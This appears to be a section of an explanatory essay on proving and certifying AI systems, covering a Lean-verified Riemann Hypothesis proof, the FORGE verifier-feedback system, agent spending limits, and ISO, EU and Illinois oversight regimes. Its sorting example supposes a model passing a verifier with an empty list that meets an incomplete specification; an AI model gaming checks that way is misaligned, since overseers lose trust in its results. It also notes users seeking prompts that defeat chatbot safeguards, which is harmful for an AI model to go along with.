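On 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof has 17 million lines in the language Lean, and the communities certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks. In *Alpöge/Claude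 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that computer checks confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November.

People could trust the proof without proving anything about Claude, because Lean's checker rejects any proof that contains an invalid step. Claude could have made thousands of mistakes during the search without changing that. People still needed to trust the checker and confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, without hidden extra assumptions, but they could do so without reading all 17 million lines.

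Programs can also have formal statements. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FORGE, a system in which a language model writes Java code from a list of requirements. Other tools translate the code into formal models for three verifiers, which check individual functions, communication between parts of the program, and whether the program can get stuck. When a verifier finds a fault, FORGE turns it into instructions for the language model, which tries again.

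The researchers ran FORGE five times on each of three robot controllers:

| Controller | Requirements | Lines of Java |
|---|---|---|
| Small ground robot | 23 | About 220 |
| Safety controller for an underwater vehicle | 51 | 613 |
| Robot that searches for chemical leaks | 81 | 618 |

All 15 runs ended with code that passed every verifier. The language model never succeeded in 30 runs where it had only one attempt. It also failed whenever FORGE gave it only compilation errors and not the verifiers' results, so the improvement came from those results and not just from extra attempts.

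Wei and colleagues call this a step towards certification under standards such as DO-178C. A certifier would still need evidence that the translation from Java into the formal models is correct, since the proofs are about those models. The method also works only for a restricted subset of Java, and people had to put considerable effort into writing the requirements.

A proof can be useless if the specification is incomplete. Suppose a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and a language model whose output must pass the verifier might produce one. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

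Dickson had expected AI to become useful for finding proofs, but he considered the model of the world and the specification harder. Success with the Riemann hypothesis and Java code is consistent with his view, because in both cases people supplied the formal statement, or at least the requirements behind it.

### Advice and actions

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to take, and it suggests 1,000 milligrams four times a day. A checker could confirm that this doesn't exceed a daily limit of 4,000 milligrams. But the advice could still be dangerous if the user has liver disease or also takes a cold remedy that contains paracetamol. To catch this, the checker would need a rule for each case and facts the user may not have mentioned. For other questions, such as whether to leave a job, people don't agree on what a correct answer would be.

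Agents are easier to check in some ways, because some of their actions pass through software with precise rules. A company could let an agent make payments only to approved suppliers and only up to £50 each. This rule doesn't limit total spending, since 20 payments of £49 comply with it and add up to £980. Engineers could add a daily limit and prove that the payment software enforces both limits, but they still couldn't prove that the agent buys the right things.

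A rule that only forbids actions also allows an agent to do nothing. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, therefore uses two limits:

> L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max.

L_system is the set of behaviours that the system can produce. It must include everything in L_min, the set of required behaviours, and nothing outside L_max, the set of permitted ones. For the purchasing agent, L_min could include ordering paper from an approved supplier when stocks are low and the supplier is available. Gopinath shows how to combine proofs about separate components into a proof about the whole system, and has checked the reasoning in Lean. The proposed method for running such checks on real AI teams still requires a proof that the software and its effects match the mathematical model.

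Engineers can write L_min and L_max only for behaviour they can describe precisely, which includes the payment limits but not "act in the company's interest".

### What current certificates and audits cover

Certification doesn't require a proof, so a general-purpose model could in principle receive a certificate on the basis of tests, documents and expert judgement. But the certificate that AI companies can most readily obtain covers an organisation's AI management system. Independent bodies issue it to companies that meet ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in 2023 whose requirements include policies, risk assessments and internal audits. Like the brake supplier's ISO 9001 certificate, it doesn't mean anyone has approved the company's products, so two companies could both hold it even if one sells a far more dangerous model than the other.

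The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, released in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models, mainly those whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A provider that signs this chapter agrees to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The provider must set measurable limits in advance, test the model, and release it only if every risk is acceptable. It must then explain this decision in a report to the EU's AI Office.

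Independent evaluators must normally take part in the tests. A provider can do without them if it shows that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The provider also decides how much risk is acceptable. Setting the limits early makes them harder to relax just before a release, but a provider can still choose lenient ones. Signing the code therefore commits the provider but doesn't certify its model. The public sees little of the evidence because providers have to publish only summaries, and only in some cases.

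Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Illinois is the first American state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Such an audit could establish whether a company carried out the tests it promised, followed its safety procedures and reported incidents, which outsiders can rarely check. But a company could pass by following a weak procedure, and an annual audit may come months after the release of a new model.

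| | What it covers | Who judges | What a good result would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ISO/IEC 42001 certificate** | An organisation's management of AI | An independent certification body | The required management system is in place |
| **EU code of practice** | A provider's handling of serious risks, including a report on each model | The provider, normally with external evaluators | The provider has assessed the risks and found them acceptable by its own limits |
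| **Illinois audit** | A large frontier developer | An independent auditor | The developer has met the obligations that the auditor checked |

### The model or the application?

Certifying an application is much easier than certifying the model inside it. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to turn doctors' dictation into letters, which a doctor must read and sign. The hospital can state the intended use, define a serious error and test the tool on real dictation. If 3,000 independent letters contain no serious errors, the failure-free formula gives 95 per cent confidence that the serious error rate is below 1 in 1,000. Engineers can also prevent the tool from prescribing drugs or sending letters by itself, and prove that the surrounding software enforces these limits.

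No similar test could show that the model is safe for every use. Gopinath points out that the same model can have different consequences when its tools, permissions or users change. An answer that is harmless as advice may cause damage when an agent acts on it directly. The statistics also depend on who chooses the inputs. Doctors have no reason to attack a dictation tool, but some users of a public chatbot will look for prompts that defeat its safeguards. Tests on ordinary conversations don't predict how often these attacks will succeed.

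However, certifying only applications would leave serious gaps. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, a certificate for the hospital's letter tool offers no protection, because an attacker will use the model another way. If the developer has published the weights, the attacker doesn't need any approved application. Assessors have to examine such abilities in the model itself, along with the security of its weights. Examining the model directly also means they don't have to repeat the work for every product built on it.

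An aircraft engine has its own type certificate, but the aircraft needs one too, because a good engine doesn't make a safe aircraft. The comparison with AI models is limited because engineers can specify an engine's thrust and operating conditions far more precisely than a language model's behaviour. A model certificate would therefore have to be limited to narrower claims, for example that independent experts tested for certain dangerous abilities and found them below a stated level. A claim that the system is acceptably safe to use would still need a certificate for the application.

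The evidence for the model and the application must also cover the same version of the model. If 500 certified applications use one model and its provider replaces it, the test results for all 500 describe the old version. Under the EU code, providers must give companies that build on their models information about the model's design, performance and intended tasks, and answer further requests within 14 days. This helps an application's maker prepare its evidence, but the maker must also be able to keep the old version running while it tests the new one.
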